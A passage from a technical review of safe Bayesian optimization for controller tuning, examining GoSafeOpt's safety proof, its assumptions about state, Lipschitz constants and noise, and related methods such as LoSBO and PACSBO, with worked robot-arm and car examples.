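$$l_n(a_s, i) - L_x\|x(k^*) - x_s\| \ge l_n(a_s, i) - L_x\left(\|x(k^*-1) - x_s\| + \Xi\right) \ge 0.$$

The program picks the pair with the largest margin, which must also be zero or more. The chosen backup therefore keeps the system within the limits for the rest of the trial. If the switch happens at the first measurement, there is no earlier test to rely on, but the system is still in $x_0$, from which every stored controller is safe.

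If the trial ends without a switch, the argument about the time before a switch applies to the whole trial, so the trajectory respected all limits. The tested parameters $a$ alone produced this trajectory from $x_0$. Therefore $g_i(a, x_0) \ge 0$ for every constraint, and the algorithm may add $a$ to the safe set with a lower bound of 0 for each $g_i$.

This last step lets the same argument apply in the next round, because each new entry in the safe set is safe and each new bound is valid. The probability of failure does not add up over GE trials, because they are all safe as long as the confidence intervals hold, and $\delta$ already covers the whole run.

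Real sensors do not measure the state exactly, so Sukhija and colleagues replace $\Xi$ with $\Xi + d$, where $d/2$ is a distance that the measurement error rarely exceeds. With $d = 0.02$, the radius in the example shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18. Their proof gives a probability for one comparison between a current and a stored measurement. A 10-second trial with 100 checks per second involves at least 1,000 comparisons, so an error probability of 0.1 per cent per comparison gives little protection over a whole trial. If the sensor error has a hard limit, setting $d$ to twice that limit avoids this problem.

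### Fixed budgets for the two stages

LSE can take many trials to finish, and the region it explores may be poor. Sukhija and colleagues therefore suggest running LSE for at most $n_{\mathrm{LSE}}$ trials, then GE for at most $n_{\mathrm{GE}}$ trials or until it finds new safe parameters. LSE then starts again, with a smaller budget if GE found nothing. This schedule lets GE discover a separate region earlier, or jump between two parts of the same region that stepwise expansion would connect only after many more trials.

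This scheme keeps the safety guarantee, because the proof needs valid bounds and stored backups but does not require LSE to have finished. According to Sukhija and colleagues, it also keeps the guarantee of finding the best discoverable parameters if the number of trials is unlimited. This also requires that the shrinking LSE budget not reach zero before LSE finishes. In practice they also limit the total number of trials, which gives up the guarantee of finding the best parameters.

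They tested different budgets in a simulation where a controller with a single parameter $a$ between −6 and 5 has to keep a noisy state near zero. The parameter affects the system only through its absolute value. When $a$ is close to 0, the controller does almost nothing and the state drifts to about 1, past the limit of 0.9. The safe parameters therefore form two separate regions, one negative and one positive. The best setting is −6, and the search started in the positive region.

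Sukhija and colleagues ran 20 trials for each choice of budgets and repeated this with 20 random seeds, with no safety violations. The search converged faster with 5 LSE trials per round than with 10, because it reached the better region sooner. But with only 1 LSE trial followed by up to 10 GE trials, it got stuck at a poor setting. This is consistent with the role of the lower bounds. After too few LSE trials, there are few backups and they protect only small neighbourhoods, so the program interrupts most GE trials. The right balance depends on the system, and the engineer has no formula for it.

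### A cheaper boundary condition

The number of stored pairs grows with every safe trial, so the check may eventually take too long for a fast machine. Sukhija and colleagues propose a version that uses only some of the stored states and sorts them into two groups. The interior set contains states whose backup has a lower bound of at least $\eta_u$ on every constraint. The marginal set contains those whose bounds lie between $\eta_l$ and $\eta_u$, where $\eta_l < \eta_u$. All interior states share one protected distance $d_u$, and all marginal states share a smaller distance $d_l$.

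For the earlier values $L_x = 2$ and $\Xi = 0.05$, let $\eta_u = 0.5$ and $\eta_l = 0.3$. The largest distances consistent with the original test are then

$$d_u = \frac{0.5}{2} - 0.05 = 0.20, \qquad d_l = \frac{0.3}{2} - 0.05 = 0.10.$$

A pair with a bound of 0.9 could protect a distance of 0.40, but in this version it is treated as protecting only 0.20. A pair with a bound of 0.29 no longer counts. The program may therefore interrupt trials that would have passed the original test, and GoSafeOpt loses its guarantee of finding the best discoverable parameters.

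Sukhija and colleagues write that safety is unaffected, but this depends on how one reads the new rule. As written, the program switches if no interior state lies within $d_u$ or no marginal state lies within $d_l$. A trial could then continue only while near both kinds of state, and the program would interrupt it right beside a very safe state if no marginal one was close. They probably mean that one nearby state of either kind is enough for the trial to continue.

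With this looser reading, the new version can switch to a backup that isn't guaranteed to work, because it takes the backup from the nearest stored state instead of the one with the largest margin. Suppose the system's state moves along a line, with a stored interior state at 0 (bound 0.5) and a stored marginal state at 0.40 (bound 0.3). At 0.20, the trial may continue because the interior state is close enough. At the next measurement, the system is at 0.24 and the program has to switch. The interior state's backup has a margin of $0.5 - 2 \cdot 0.24 = 0.02$. But the marginal state is nearer, and its backup has a margin of $0.3 - 2 \cdot 0.16 = -0.02$, so it isn't guaranteed to work.

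The literal reading avoids this. If a marginal state was within 0.10 at the previous measurement, the nearest stored state is now at most 0.15 away, and a bound of 0.3 is just enough for that distance. With the looser reading, the engineer can restore the guarantee by choosing the backup with the largest margin, as in the original algorithm. This takes little extra time because the program chooses a backup only once per trial.

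For their experiments, Sukhija and colleagues changed the method further. They could measure the safety margin from each moment of a trial onwards, so they fitted a GP to parameters and states together and used its lower bound for each stored pair. This can allow longer trials, because a controller may stay further from danger later in its trajectory than earlier. But the confidence intervals then depend on an assumption about the joint function of parameters and states, as in GoSafe. To keep the GP fast, they typically added only 50 to 100 pairs per trial. Once the GP held more than 1,000 pairs, they kept a random selection of 500 that favoured pairs with bounds close to zero.

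They also set the two distances through the kernel instead of calculating them from $L_x$ and $\Xi$. A stored state counts as close if the kernel gives it a high enough correlation with the current state. Their listed thresholds are 0.94 for interior states and 0.90 for marginal ones. With the squared exponential kernel, these correspond to distances of 0.35 and 0.46 length scales, so the safer interior states would get the smaller distance, contrary to the definition. The list may have the two values swapped. Either way, the thresholds came from simulation and cautious trials on the robot arm, so Theorem 4.1 does not directly cover the version that ran on it.

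## What the safety guarantee assumes about the system

GoSafeOpt takes four assumptions from SafeOpt. The engineer must know a safe seed, a bound on the RKHS norm of every constraint, a Lipschitz constant $L_a$ for changes in the parameters, and a limit on the measurement noise. These are enough as long as the algorithm tries only certified parameters. Switching controllers during a trial requires six more assumptions, which concern how the machine moves:

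| Assumption | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| The program measures the full state | Comparing the current state with stored ones |
| The next movement depends only on the present state and the controller | Inferring that a controller is safe from every state it visited in a safe trial |
| The state moves at most $\Xi$ between measurements | Covering the time until the next measurement |
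| A backup's safety margin changes by at most $L_x$ per unit of distance between states | Extending safety from a stored state to its neighbours |
| Each constraint is the minimum of a function of the state along the trajectory | Joining the parts of a trial before and after a switch |
| The backup takes over at once | Starting the backup's trajectory in the measured state |

The guarantee requires each constraint to be a minimum over the trajectory, which rules out accumulated quantities such as energy use unless the remaining budget is included as a state variable. The other five assumptions can fail on ordinary machines.

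### A state that leaves nothing out

If the sensors miss something that affects the motion, a safe situation and a dangerous one can give the same readings. For example, a program that measures only an arm's position could store a position as safe during a slow trial, then rely on it in a fast one, when the arm is moving too quickly for the backup to keep it off the wall.

The program can easily calculate velocity from two successive positions, but the calculation magnifies sensor errors. If each position is accurate to 0.1 mm and the measurements are 4 ms apart, the velocity can be wrong by 5 cm per second. Other variables are harder to infer. Grease that warms up during a trial lowers the friction in a joint, and liquid in a bottle keeps sloshing after the hand has stopped. The engineer can add a sensor for such a variable. Letting the joint cool and the liquid settle before each trial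 also helps the trials start alike, but the friction and the liquid can still change during a trial.

Extra state variables add little to GoSafeOpt's memory use because it doesn't use a grid of states. But each extra variable can only increase the distance between two states, so fewer stored states count as close to the current one and GoSafeOpt interrupts more trials.

If the target moves, the state must also include either time or progress along the path. In the path-following simulation by Sukhija and colleagues, progress runs from 0 to 1, and one of the tuned parameters sets how many time steps the arm takes to complete the path, from 100 up to 500. After a switch, the backup has to continue from the current point on the path.

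Including progress in the state helps only if the closeness test gives it enough weight. Sukhija and colleagues measured closeness by the kernel's correlation. For this simulation they list seven length scales for the state, the last of which is 10. If that one belongs to progress, the beginning and end of the path are only a tenth of a length scale apart and their correlation is 0.995, well above the threshold of 0.94, so progress had almost no effect on the test. For the real arm, which also followed a moving target, they list six state variables, and progress is not one of them. Omitting it may have done little harm if the path never returned to the same place, because position then roughly determines progress, but Theorem 4.1, the safety theorem, does not cover this case.

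Delayed commands are another hidden part of the state. If the motors respond 30 ms late and the program sends 100 commands per second, three commands are always pending. After a switch, the machine still executes the tested controller's last three commands. The engineer can add the pending commands to the state, or treat the delay as a late switch and allow for the extra movement.

A backup with a memory, such as a running total of past errors, needs the right starting value when it takes over. Because the memory is only a number in the program, the program can store it with each state and load it at the switch. The memory therefore adds nothing to the distance between the current state and the stored one.

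### How far the machine can move before the switch

The one-step bound $\Xi$ must hold for every possible command, including those from untried controllers. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that $\Xi$ can be hard to estimate and suggest using simulators, simple physical models or controlled experiments, such as runs with the safe seed. Experiments with the seed alone can underestimate the bound. In the simplified arm, gain 5 accelerates the hand at up to 50 cm/s², but gain 26 does so at up to 260 cm/s². Limits on the motors' force and speed are a safer basis for the bound because they apply to all controllers.

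Velocity usually accounts for most of $\Xi$. Suppose the hand's speed cannot exceed 1 m/s and its acceleration cannot exceed 20 m/s². Within 10 ms, its position changes by at most 1 cm, but its velocity can change by 20 cm/s. If the program measures position in centimetres and velocity in centimetres per second when computing distance, $\Xi$ is about 20. With $L_x = 1$, a backup would need a clearance of 20 cm before a trial could begin.

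Separate constants for position and velocity make the test less strict. Under gain 5, shifting the starting position by 1 cm changes the smallest clearance by at most 1 cm, and changing the starting velocity by 1 cm/s changes it by at most 0.26 cm. The required clearance is then about $1 + 0.26 \cdot 20 = 6.2$ cm. Checking every millisecond instead of every 10 ms reduces this to about 0.6 cm.

More frequent checks do not help when the state jumps. A robot's foot that lands at 1 m/s loses that speed almost instantly, so $\Xi$ has to include the whole jump, however short the interval between checks. Impacts also conflict with the assumption that the equations of motion are Lipschitz continuous. Sukhija and colleagues name legged robots as a possible application, but the theorem would apply to them only with a different treatment of contact.

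$\Xi$ has to account for the time between checks, which can be longer than the time between measurements. On the real arm, Sukhija and colleagues measured the state 250 times per second but checked the boundary condition only 100 times per second. A check may use a measurement that is 4 ms old, and the next chance to switch comes 10 ms later. $\Xi$ therefore has to cover 14 ms of motion, plus any further motion before the backup takes effect.

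### Why $L_x$ is an assumption about recovery

The boundary condition uses $L_x$ to extend a backup's safety from a stored state to nearby ones, but Sukhija and colleagues do not state a separate assumption for this constant. Under their Assumption 2.2, the constraints are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, but they are functions of the parameters alone. The proof then cites this assumption for changes in the state, although Lipschitz continuity in the state is a much stronger claim about the machine.

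To see how much stronger, let $\dot x = F(x)$ describe the machine under a backup controller, and suppose that $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. For two trajectories $x(t)$ and $y(t)$, this gives

$$\|x(t)-y(t)\| \le \|x(0)-y(0)\| + L\int_0^t \|x(\tau)-y(\tau)\|\,d\tau.$$

Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about such integral bounds, then implies

$$\|x(t)-y(t)\| \le e^{Lt}\,\|x(0)-y(0)\|.$$

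The trajectories can therefore separate exponentially. Let $\bar L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the immediate constraint $\bar g$, and let $t^*$ be the time within a trial of length $T$ at which the trajectory $y$ comes closest to violating the limit. Writing $g(x(0))$ for the backup's margin from $x(0)$, we get

$$g(x(0)) \le \bar g(x(t^*)) \le \bar g(y(t^*)) + \bar L e^{Lt^*}\|x(0)-y(0)\| \le g(y(0)) + \bar L e^{LT}\|x(0)-y(0)\|.$$

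The same holds with $x$ and $y$ swapped, so $L_x = \bar L e^{LT}$ is always large enough. For $L = 1$ per second and a 5-second trial, $L_x$ is about 148 times the constraint's constant $\bar L$.

A constant this large makes monitored trials almost impossible. With $\bar L = 1$, a backup with a lower bound of 0.5 protects only the states within 0.0034 of the stored state. If $\Xi = 0.05$, the backup would need a margin of 7.4 before a trial could begin. The formal definition of the constraint covers trajectories that never end, for which the formula gives no finite constant.

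Some systems are this sensitive. Suppose the state follows $\dot x = x$ under the backup and must stay below 2 for 5 seconds. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 1.48, so the trial is safe by a good margin. Starting from 0.02, it reaches 2.97, which breaks the limit. A pole balanced exactly upright with its motors off is a more extreme case. In theory it stays upright forever, but it falls from any other angle, however close, so no finite $L_x$ can cover it.

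For many controllers, Grönwall's inequality is far too pessimistic, because $L$ limits how fast two trajectories can move relative to each other, whether they move apart or together. For the simplified arm under gain 5, $L$ is 5.4 per second, which allows the distance to grow by a factor of about 500 billion in 5 seconds. The actual $L_x$ for the clearance is 1, the same as the constraint's own constant.

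The constant stays small when the machine and its backup form a contracting system, in which all trajectories approach each other. This is the case if, for some $\lambda > 0$ and all states $x$ and $y$,

$$(x-y)^{\mathsf T}\left(F(x)-F(y)\right) \le -\lambda\|x-y\|^2.$$

The left-hand side is half the rate at which the squared distance between the two trajectories changes, so

$$\|x(t)-y(t)\| \le e^{-\lambda t}\,\|x(0)-y(0)\|.$$

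Two trajectories are then never further apart than at the start, and $L_x = \bar L$ is enough for a trial of any length. Gain 5 satisfies the condition with $\lambda = 1$ if we measure distance in a suitable way. For two states whose positions differ by $\Delta s$ and whose velocities differ by $\Delta v$, the quantity

$$\sqrt{\Delta s^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta s + \Delta v}{2}\right)^2}$$

shrinks exactly like $e^{-t}$. After 5 seconds, less than 1 per cent of the original difference is left.

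The proof applies $L_x$ only to the backup controllers, so the controller under test may be very unstable as long as the backups bring nearby trajectories back together. But GoSafeOpt stores the states from every safe trial, including trials of controllers that are safe from $x_0$ but very sensitive elsewhere. An engineer who knows which controllers are well damped could store only their states. The safety proof would still hold with fewer stored states, but the program might interrupt more trials.

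### When no backup can help

A car at 20 m/s whose brakes slow it by 8 m/s² needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 8) = 25$ m to stop. If it is 24 m from a wall, it has not yet violated its limit, but no controller can prevent the crash. The program must end the trial while the car can still stop.

The constraint alone does not show this, because the distance to the wall does not depend on speed. The backup's margin shrinks as speed increases. Full braking from distance $D$ and speed $v$ stops the car $D - v^2/16$ metres from the wall, so at 20 m/s each additional metre per second reduces that margin by about 2.5 m.

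Suppose that in an earlier trial the car started braking 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and stopped 5 m short of it. It is now 30 m away again, but moving at 22 m/s. An engineer who used the constraint's own constant, $\bar L = 1$, would conclude that braking still leaves at least 3 m. But the car needs 30.25 m to stop, so it would hit the wall. A constant of 2.75, which is correct for speeds up to 22 m/s, gives a guaranteed margin of −0.5 m, so the program would have switched earlier.

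The program must brake earlier to allow for the time between checks and any delay in the brakes. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the tested controller may accelerate at 3 m/s², the car can travel 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. It then needs 25.8 m to stop, so the trial may continue only if the car is at least 27.8 m from the wall. If the brakes also take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4.1 m and this minimum rises to 31.8 m.

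### Sensor errors and random disturbances

When the sensors are inexact, the program compares a measured state $y = x + \varepsilon$ with a stored measurement $y_s = x_s + \varepsilon_s$. The true distance can exceed the measured one by at most the sum of the two errors:

$$\|x - x_s\| \le \|y - y_s\| + \|\varepsilon\| + \|\varepsilon_s\|.$$

This is why Sukhija and colleagues replace $\Xi$ with $\Xi + d$. They choose $d$ so that each error is at most $d/2$ with probability at least $\sqrt{1-\delta_2}$. Both errors are then at most $d/2$ with probability at least $1-\delta_2$. The failure probability $\delta_2$ is added to the $\delta$ from the confidence intervals.

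This calculation assumes the program picked the stored state in advance. But the program searches thousands of stored states for one that seems close enough, which favours states whose errors make them look closer than they are. This is another reason to work with a hard limit on the errors.

Even with a hard limit, the correction covers only the decision to continue. When the program switches, it picks the backup with the largest measured margin, and the true margin can be smaller by $L_x d$. With $L_x = 2$ and $d = 0.02$, the program could choose a backup whose guaranteed margin is −0.04, even when a better one is available. The engineer can fix this by having the program switch to the backup that passed the previous check, which is still guaranteed to work. Replacing $\Xi$ with $\Xi + 2d$ also works, but interrupts more trials.

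Sensor errors also affect the motion, because the controller reacts to them. Sukhija and colleagues assume that their noise model for the trial's results captures this effect. That may be reasonable for the measured safety margin, but the backup argument also depends on a controller repeating its trajectory when the system returns to the same state. With noisy feedback, the trajectory repeats only approximately.

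Random disturbances such as gusts of wind cause the same difficulty. A backup that once worked from a stored state may fail from that state the next time. The theorem assumes a deterministic system, so it does not cover the earlier one-parameter simulation with a noisy state.

If the disturbance changes the state's rate of motion by at most $W$, the engineer can allow for it by subtracting a margin from every stored lower bound. In a contracting system, the disturbances in two trials can push the trajectories at most $2W/\lambda$ further apart, so with $\bar L = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $W = 0.02$, a margin of 0.04 is enough. Without contraction, the margin is $2W(e^{LT}-1)/L$, which is 5.9 for the same $W$ with $L = 1$ and $T = 5$. Normally distributed disturbances are unbounded, so the engineer has to accept some additional probability of failure.

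Even ordinary SafeOpt trials can be unsafe if the margin varies between trials, because the algorithm treats this variation as measurement noise and estimates the average margin. If a controller's clearance averages 0.1 cm with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm, the arm hits the wall in about 37 per cent of trials (assuming a normal distribution). The constraint has to describe a bad trial, for example by subtracting a few standard deviations from the average margin.

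The starting state can vary too. Sukhija and colleagues suggest treating it as a context, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did with operating conditions. The seed then has to be safe from every possible starting state. If the starting states form a continuous range, Sukhija and colleagues propose dividing it into a grid, as in GoSafe, but the grid becomes very large when many variables differ at the start.

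### A bound that engineers cannot derive

The confidence intervals need an upper bound $B$ on each constraint's RKHS norm. According to Fiedler and colleagues, no known method derives such a bound from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. The norm equals a limit over finite sets of points or, for many kernels, an integral over frequencies that penalizes rapid variation. These formulas help explain what the norm measures, but an engineer who knows an arm's mass and friction still cannot use them to calculate $B$. Calculations from finitely many function values generally give only lower bounds on the norm.

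Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. They scored final performance as 100 per cent if the algorithm found the best value and 0 if it only reached the safety threshold.

| Version | Runs that did not start (%) | Runs with a violation (%) | Violations for the worst function (%) | Final performance (%) |
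|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9 | 3.95 | 28.6 | 88.8 |
| $B = 2.5$ (too small) | 3.2 | 0.86 | 13.4 | 88.8 |
| $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.4 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| $B = 20$ (too large) | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 76.7 |
| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.9 |

The versions with a norm bound had a target failure probability of 1 per cent. With $B = 2.5$, the average failure rate across functions was below this, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and the algorithm failed in 13.4 per cent of runs on the worst one. A more cautious bound, twice the correct one, more than doubled the share of runs that did not start.

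A correct norm bound doesn't help if the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs when they used a length scale four times too large. For the worst function, they report 943 violations in 10,000 runs, or 9.43 per cent. The worst function can't have a rate below the average, so one of the figures must be wrong, but both are far above 1 per cent.

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is their alternative. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose trials, but not to decide what is safe. Suppose that measurement errors never exceed $E$. If a trial at $a_n$ measured a margin of $y_n$, the true margin is at least $y_n - E$, so the algorithm may add every parameter $a$ with

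$$y_n - E - L_a\|a - a_n\| \ge 0.$$

In the first arm example, the trial at gain 20 measured a clearance of 15 cm. If the error is at most 3 cm and the clearance changes by at most 2 cm per unit of gain, the rule certifies all gains within 6 units, from 14 to 26. SafeOpt certified the same whole-number gains, but it also needed a valid confidence interval.

If both constants are correct, LoSBO's guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. The engineer can also change the kernel or the multiplier during the search without affecting safety. In return, Fiedler and colleagues give up the proof that the search explores everything within reach, and they suspect the search could fail to in unusual cases.

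This solves the practical problem only if engineers can find a safe value for $L_a$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can derive it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown as well. An engineer can at least interpret a Lipschitz constant physically, for example as centimetres of clearance per unit of gain. But engineers cannot determine a safe value from the trials, because the steepest drop may lie among parameters they have not tried.

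Neither paper on LoSBO extends it to global exploration, but the safety part of such an extension looks simple. GoSafeOpt's proof for monitored trials only requires that certified parameters are safe and that the lower bounds are valid. Apart from unused seeds, every stored backup has completed a trial from $x_0$, so $y_n - E$ is a valid lower bound for it. A backup with a measured margin of 0.65 and an error of at most 0.15 would get a bound of 0.50, which the boundary condition could use directly. The resulting algorithm would not need an RKHS norm for its safety, but it would still need $L_x$ and $\Xi$.

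### Estimating the norm and the noise

PACSBO still uses the RKHS norm but estimates it from data. In each round, a small neural network, trained on SafeOpt runs on artificial functions with known norms, predicts the norm from the trials so far. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the current measurements and compares the prediction with their average norm plus a statistical margin. If the prediction is still below this value after a set number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies the prediction by a user-chosen safety factor.

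The estimate tightens as data accumulate. In an example with a true norm of 1, the comparison required a bound of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. PACSBO also calculates separate norms for the area around the trials, so roughness far away does not slow the search near the seed.

But the theorem behind the comparison assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the random functions vary too little. The user controls this variation by limiting the random functions' coefficients, so PACSBO replaces one hard-to-justify number with another. The theorem also covers only a single estimate. If each estimate has a failure probability of 0.1, the probabilities add up to 1.5 over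 15 rounds, which gives no guarantee.

The experiments are encouraging but small. On an artificial function with norm 2, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 0.4. PACSBO started with a similarly low value but corrected it and stayed safe. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned two gains of a real pendulum, using Baumann and colleagues' set-up for GoSafe, and had no failures in 15 measurements. They leave a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to future work.

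PACSBO extends SafeOpt and does not include global exploration. Jumping to another safe region would cause a problem for its local norms, because it defines the area around the trials as their convex hull, the smallest set without dents or gaps that contains them all. Once trials exist in two safe regions, this hull also includes parameters in the unsafe gap between them, where the constraint may change most abruptly. Using a separate hull for each region might avoid this problem.

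SafeOpt's theory assumes that noise causes large errors no more often than a normal distribution would. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) name radar sensors, lidar sensors and network delays as cases where large errors are more common. The size of the errors may also depend on the parameters.

The method draws many random samples from the noise distribution and uses the largest as a bound. For a single function and a single round, 459 samples give 99 per cent confidence that the noise exceeds this bound at most 1 per cent of the time. The algorithm draws more samples in later rounds so that the confidence holds for the whole search. The noise can still exceed its bound 1 per cent of the time in each round, so the chance of this happening at least once over 50 trials could be about 40 per cent, although one such case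 does not necessarily invalidate the confidence interval.

To use this method, the engineer must be able to sample the noise. Repeated trials with the seed can provide samples if the noise is the same everywhere, but if it depends on the parameters, the engineer needs a model of the noise for parameters not yet tried. The method still requires a known RKHS norm. It guarantees finding only the best parameters that stepwise expansion can reach from the seed, so it does not explore globally either. GoSafeOpt could use this method's intervals if they hold throughout the search.

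### How the constants get their values

Sukhija and colleagues agree that the assumptions are crucial for the guarantees and hard to verify in practice, but they say engineers have used such algorithms safely in many applications. For their own robot arm, they used a simulator to find plausible ranges for the kernel's settings, the confidence multiplier and the distances in the boundary condition. They then fixed the multiplier and adjusted the rest through cautious trials on the real arm. They call for more research on the gap between theory and practice.

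Fiedler and colleagues consider such an adjustment phase outside the problem SafeOpt is meant to solve, because no trial may fail, including the first. Cautious trials near the seed carry little risk, but they reveal little about the constants that matter most during a jump. They show how a slow controller moves the arm, but $\Xi$ has to cover the most aggressive controller. They also rarely bring the arm into the fast states near the wall where a backup would have to take over, so the value of $L_x$ there depends mainly on the simulator.

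The engineer can at least use the simulator to detect when a value of $L_x$ is too small. To do this, the engineer can start each backup from pairs of nearby states and divide the difference in safety margin by the distance between the states. The largest ratio is a lower bound on $L_x$, since an untested pair may give a larger one. If this ratio keeps growing as the simulated trials get longer, the backup is not contracting, and the engineer should not rely on it after a switch.

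## Which optima the jumps can reach, and at what cost

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt keep every trial safe if their constants are valid. This doesn't guarantee that the jumps lead to better controllers, since an algorithm that interrupted every trial outside the safe set would be equally safe and would find nothing new. Whether they do depends on where the system's trajectories go.

### What "globally optimal" means

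The safe global optimum $a^*$ is the candidate in $\mathcal{A}$ with the highest objective among those that satisfy every constraint when the system starts from $x_0$. It is therefore global only over a finite list of settings for one type of controller and one starting state. Both groups' theorems guarantee finding this optimum only under a condition, although each group presents its algorithm as a way to find it.

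For GoSafe, the condition concerns the trajectory $x^*(t)$ from $x_0$ under $a^*$. Baumann and colleagues show in their Corollary 1 that if this trajectory never touches the border of $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, the closure of pairs that GoSafe can eventually certify, that is, if

$$[x^*(t)]_\mu \notin \partial \bar R_\epsilon(S_0) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ GoSafe finds parameters that score within $\epsilon$ of $a^*$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because GoSafe may also certify $a^*$ by stepwise expansion from neighbouring parameters whose trajectories avoid the border.

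Sukhija and colleagues split the question for GoSafeOpt into two parts. The first concerns discoverable parameters (Definition 4.2), those in the stepwise closure $\bar R^c_\epsilon(A)$ of some already certified set $A \subseteq S_n$. Theorem 4.3 says that if $a^*$ is discoverable at some finite iteration $\tilde n$, there is a finite $n^* \ge \tilde n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

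$$f(\hat a_n) \ge f(a^*) - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } n \ge n^*,$$

where $\hat a_n$ is the algorithm's recommendation after $n$ trials.

This theorem assumes that the search already has a foothold in the right region. Lemma A.18 gives a condition under which a jump provides one. It uses the set of covered states,

$$\mathcal{X}^s_n = \bigcup_{(a_s, x_s) \in B_n} \left\{ x : \|x - x_s\| \le \frac{1}{L_x}\min_i l_n(a_s, i) - \Xi \right\},$$

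which are exactly the states where the boundary condition lets a trial continue. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $a^*$ becomes discoverable if some uncertified parameters $a_{GE}$ have two properties:

- Every state measured in a trial with $a_{GE}$ lies in $\mathcal{X}^s_n$.
- Stepwise expansion from $a_{GE}$ reaches $a^*$, so that $a^* \in \bar R^c_\epsilon(\{a_{GE}\})$.

A jump therefore requires overlap in the state space rather than a connection in the parameter space, so the unsafe gap between the seed and $a_{GE}$ can be any width. The optimum's trajectory may leave the covered states, as long as some other controller in its region stays within them. With SafeOpt, by contrast, the seed alone determines which optimum can be found.

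The engineer can't check these conditions beforehand, since they concern trajectories that nobody has observed. The end of the search doesn't show whether they held, either. When GoSafeOpt stops, all uncertified parameters are on its list of interrupted trials, with no way to distinguish the unsafe ones from those whose trials merely left the covered states.

### Two routes around a post

Suppose a robot hand has to cross a table from $(0, 0)$ to $(40, 0)$, in centimetres. A square post covers the area where the first coordinate is between 15 and 25 and the second is between −5 and 5. The hand moves so slowly that its position is the whole state, and the safety constraint is its clearance from the post.

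The seed, a gain of 20, moves the hand around the upper side of the post, passing through $(20, 10)$ halfway. Its clearance has a lower bound of 5 cm. With $L_x = 2$ and $\Xi = 0.5$, every recorded position covers a disc of radius $5/2 - 0.5 = 2$ cm.

In the first case, the hand cuts the corner and hits the post at gains between 35 and 50, but follows the planned route again at higher gains. At gain 20 it passes within 1 cm of every point on that route, and at gain 60 it stays within 0.5 cm of the route. Every position at gain 60 is therefore within 1.5 cm of the path at gain 20. The recorded positions on that path are at most 0.5 cm apart, which adds at most 0.25 cm, so the nearest one is at most 1.75 cm away. The trial at gain 60 finishes without a switch. If the best gain is 70, local exploration can then move there from 60. In a trial at gain 40, the hand would leave the covered zone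 on its way to the post, and the program would interrupt the trial.

In the second case, the best controller takes a shorter route below the post, through $(20, -8)$. This route is safe, with a clearance of 3 cm. Both routes start at the same point, but they soon separate, and the program interrupts the trial after 2 or 3 cm. The routes are 18 cm apart at the halfway point.

Better measurements on the upper route would not extend coverage to the lower passage. A covered state always has a working backup, so no covered disc can include any part of the post. Any recorded position whose second coordinate is −5 or more is at least as close to the post's edge at $(20, -5)$ as to any point directly below that edge. A disc around that position large enough to reach the lower passage there would therefore include part of the post. Only positions recorded on the lower side can cover the passage, and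 trials that take the upper route don't record any.

A controller that turned towards the lower side and stopped before the post could begin to open the passage, if the controller's parameters allow this behaviour. Alternatively, in stage S2, GoSafe could start a known controller from positions near the target and work backwards round the lower side, if that controller is safe from those positions. This could cover the passage, but someone would have to place the hand at each starting position.

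### How one jump makes the next possible

Each completed trial adds its states to the set of backups, so a jump that fails today may succeed later. The hand on the rail shows how far such a chain can go. The hand starts at 2 cm and must not pass 10 cm, with $L_x = 2$ and $\Xi = 0.5$. A gain that brings it to rest at $r$ has a margin of $10 - r$. Once the algorithm has measured this margin, later trials may continue up to

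$$r + \frac{10 - r}{2} - 0.5 = 4.5 + \frac{r}{2}.$$

In the earlier example, gain 4 brought the hand to rest at 6 cm and raised the limit to 7.5 cm. Suppose there are further safe gains, separated from each other by gains that push the hand past 10 cm:

| Gain | Resting position (cm) | Limit before the trial (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.4 | 7.50 | Completed, new limit 8.20 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.20 | Completed, new limit 8.55 |
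| 10 | 8.5 | 8.55 | Completed, new limit 8.75 |
| 12 | 9.3 | 8.75 | Interrupted |

If the algorithm had tried gain 10 first, the program would have interrupted the trial just past 7.5 cm. A trial at gain 10 could have finished only after trials at gains 6 and 8 had finished.

The gains in such a chain approach 9 cm, where $4.5 + r/2 = r$, but never exceed it. At 9 cm, the safety margin is 1 cm, which equals $L_x \Xi$, and a backup with this margin or less adds no coverage. Gain 12 is safe by 0.7 cm, but no sequence of jumps can reach it. Thin safety margins therefore limit jumps much as they limit stepwise expansion.

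The chain also depends on which controllers have run. GoSafeOpt may certify parameters without trying them, because local exploration runs only expanders and maximizers, and these untried parameters contribute no states. A controller with a poor score can therefore be worth trying if it takes the system to new states, but GoSafeOpt has no rule for selecting controllers on this basis.

### Do good controllers visit familiar states?

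Sukhija and colleagues argue that the condition in Lemma A.18 holds in many practical cases, because optimal and near-optimal parameters tend to visit states similar to those visited by other safe parameters. They call this an empirical observation but report no measurement of the overlap. Their successful jumps show that some controllers beyond the seed's region passed the boundary condition used in the experiments. This is only indirect evidence, because that condition differs from the one in the lemma.

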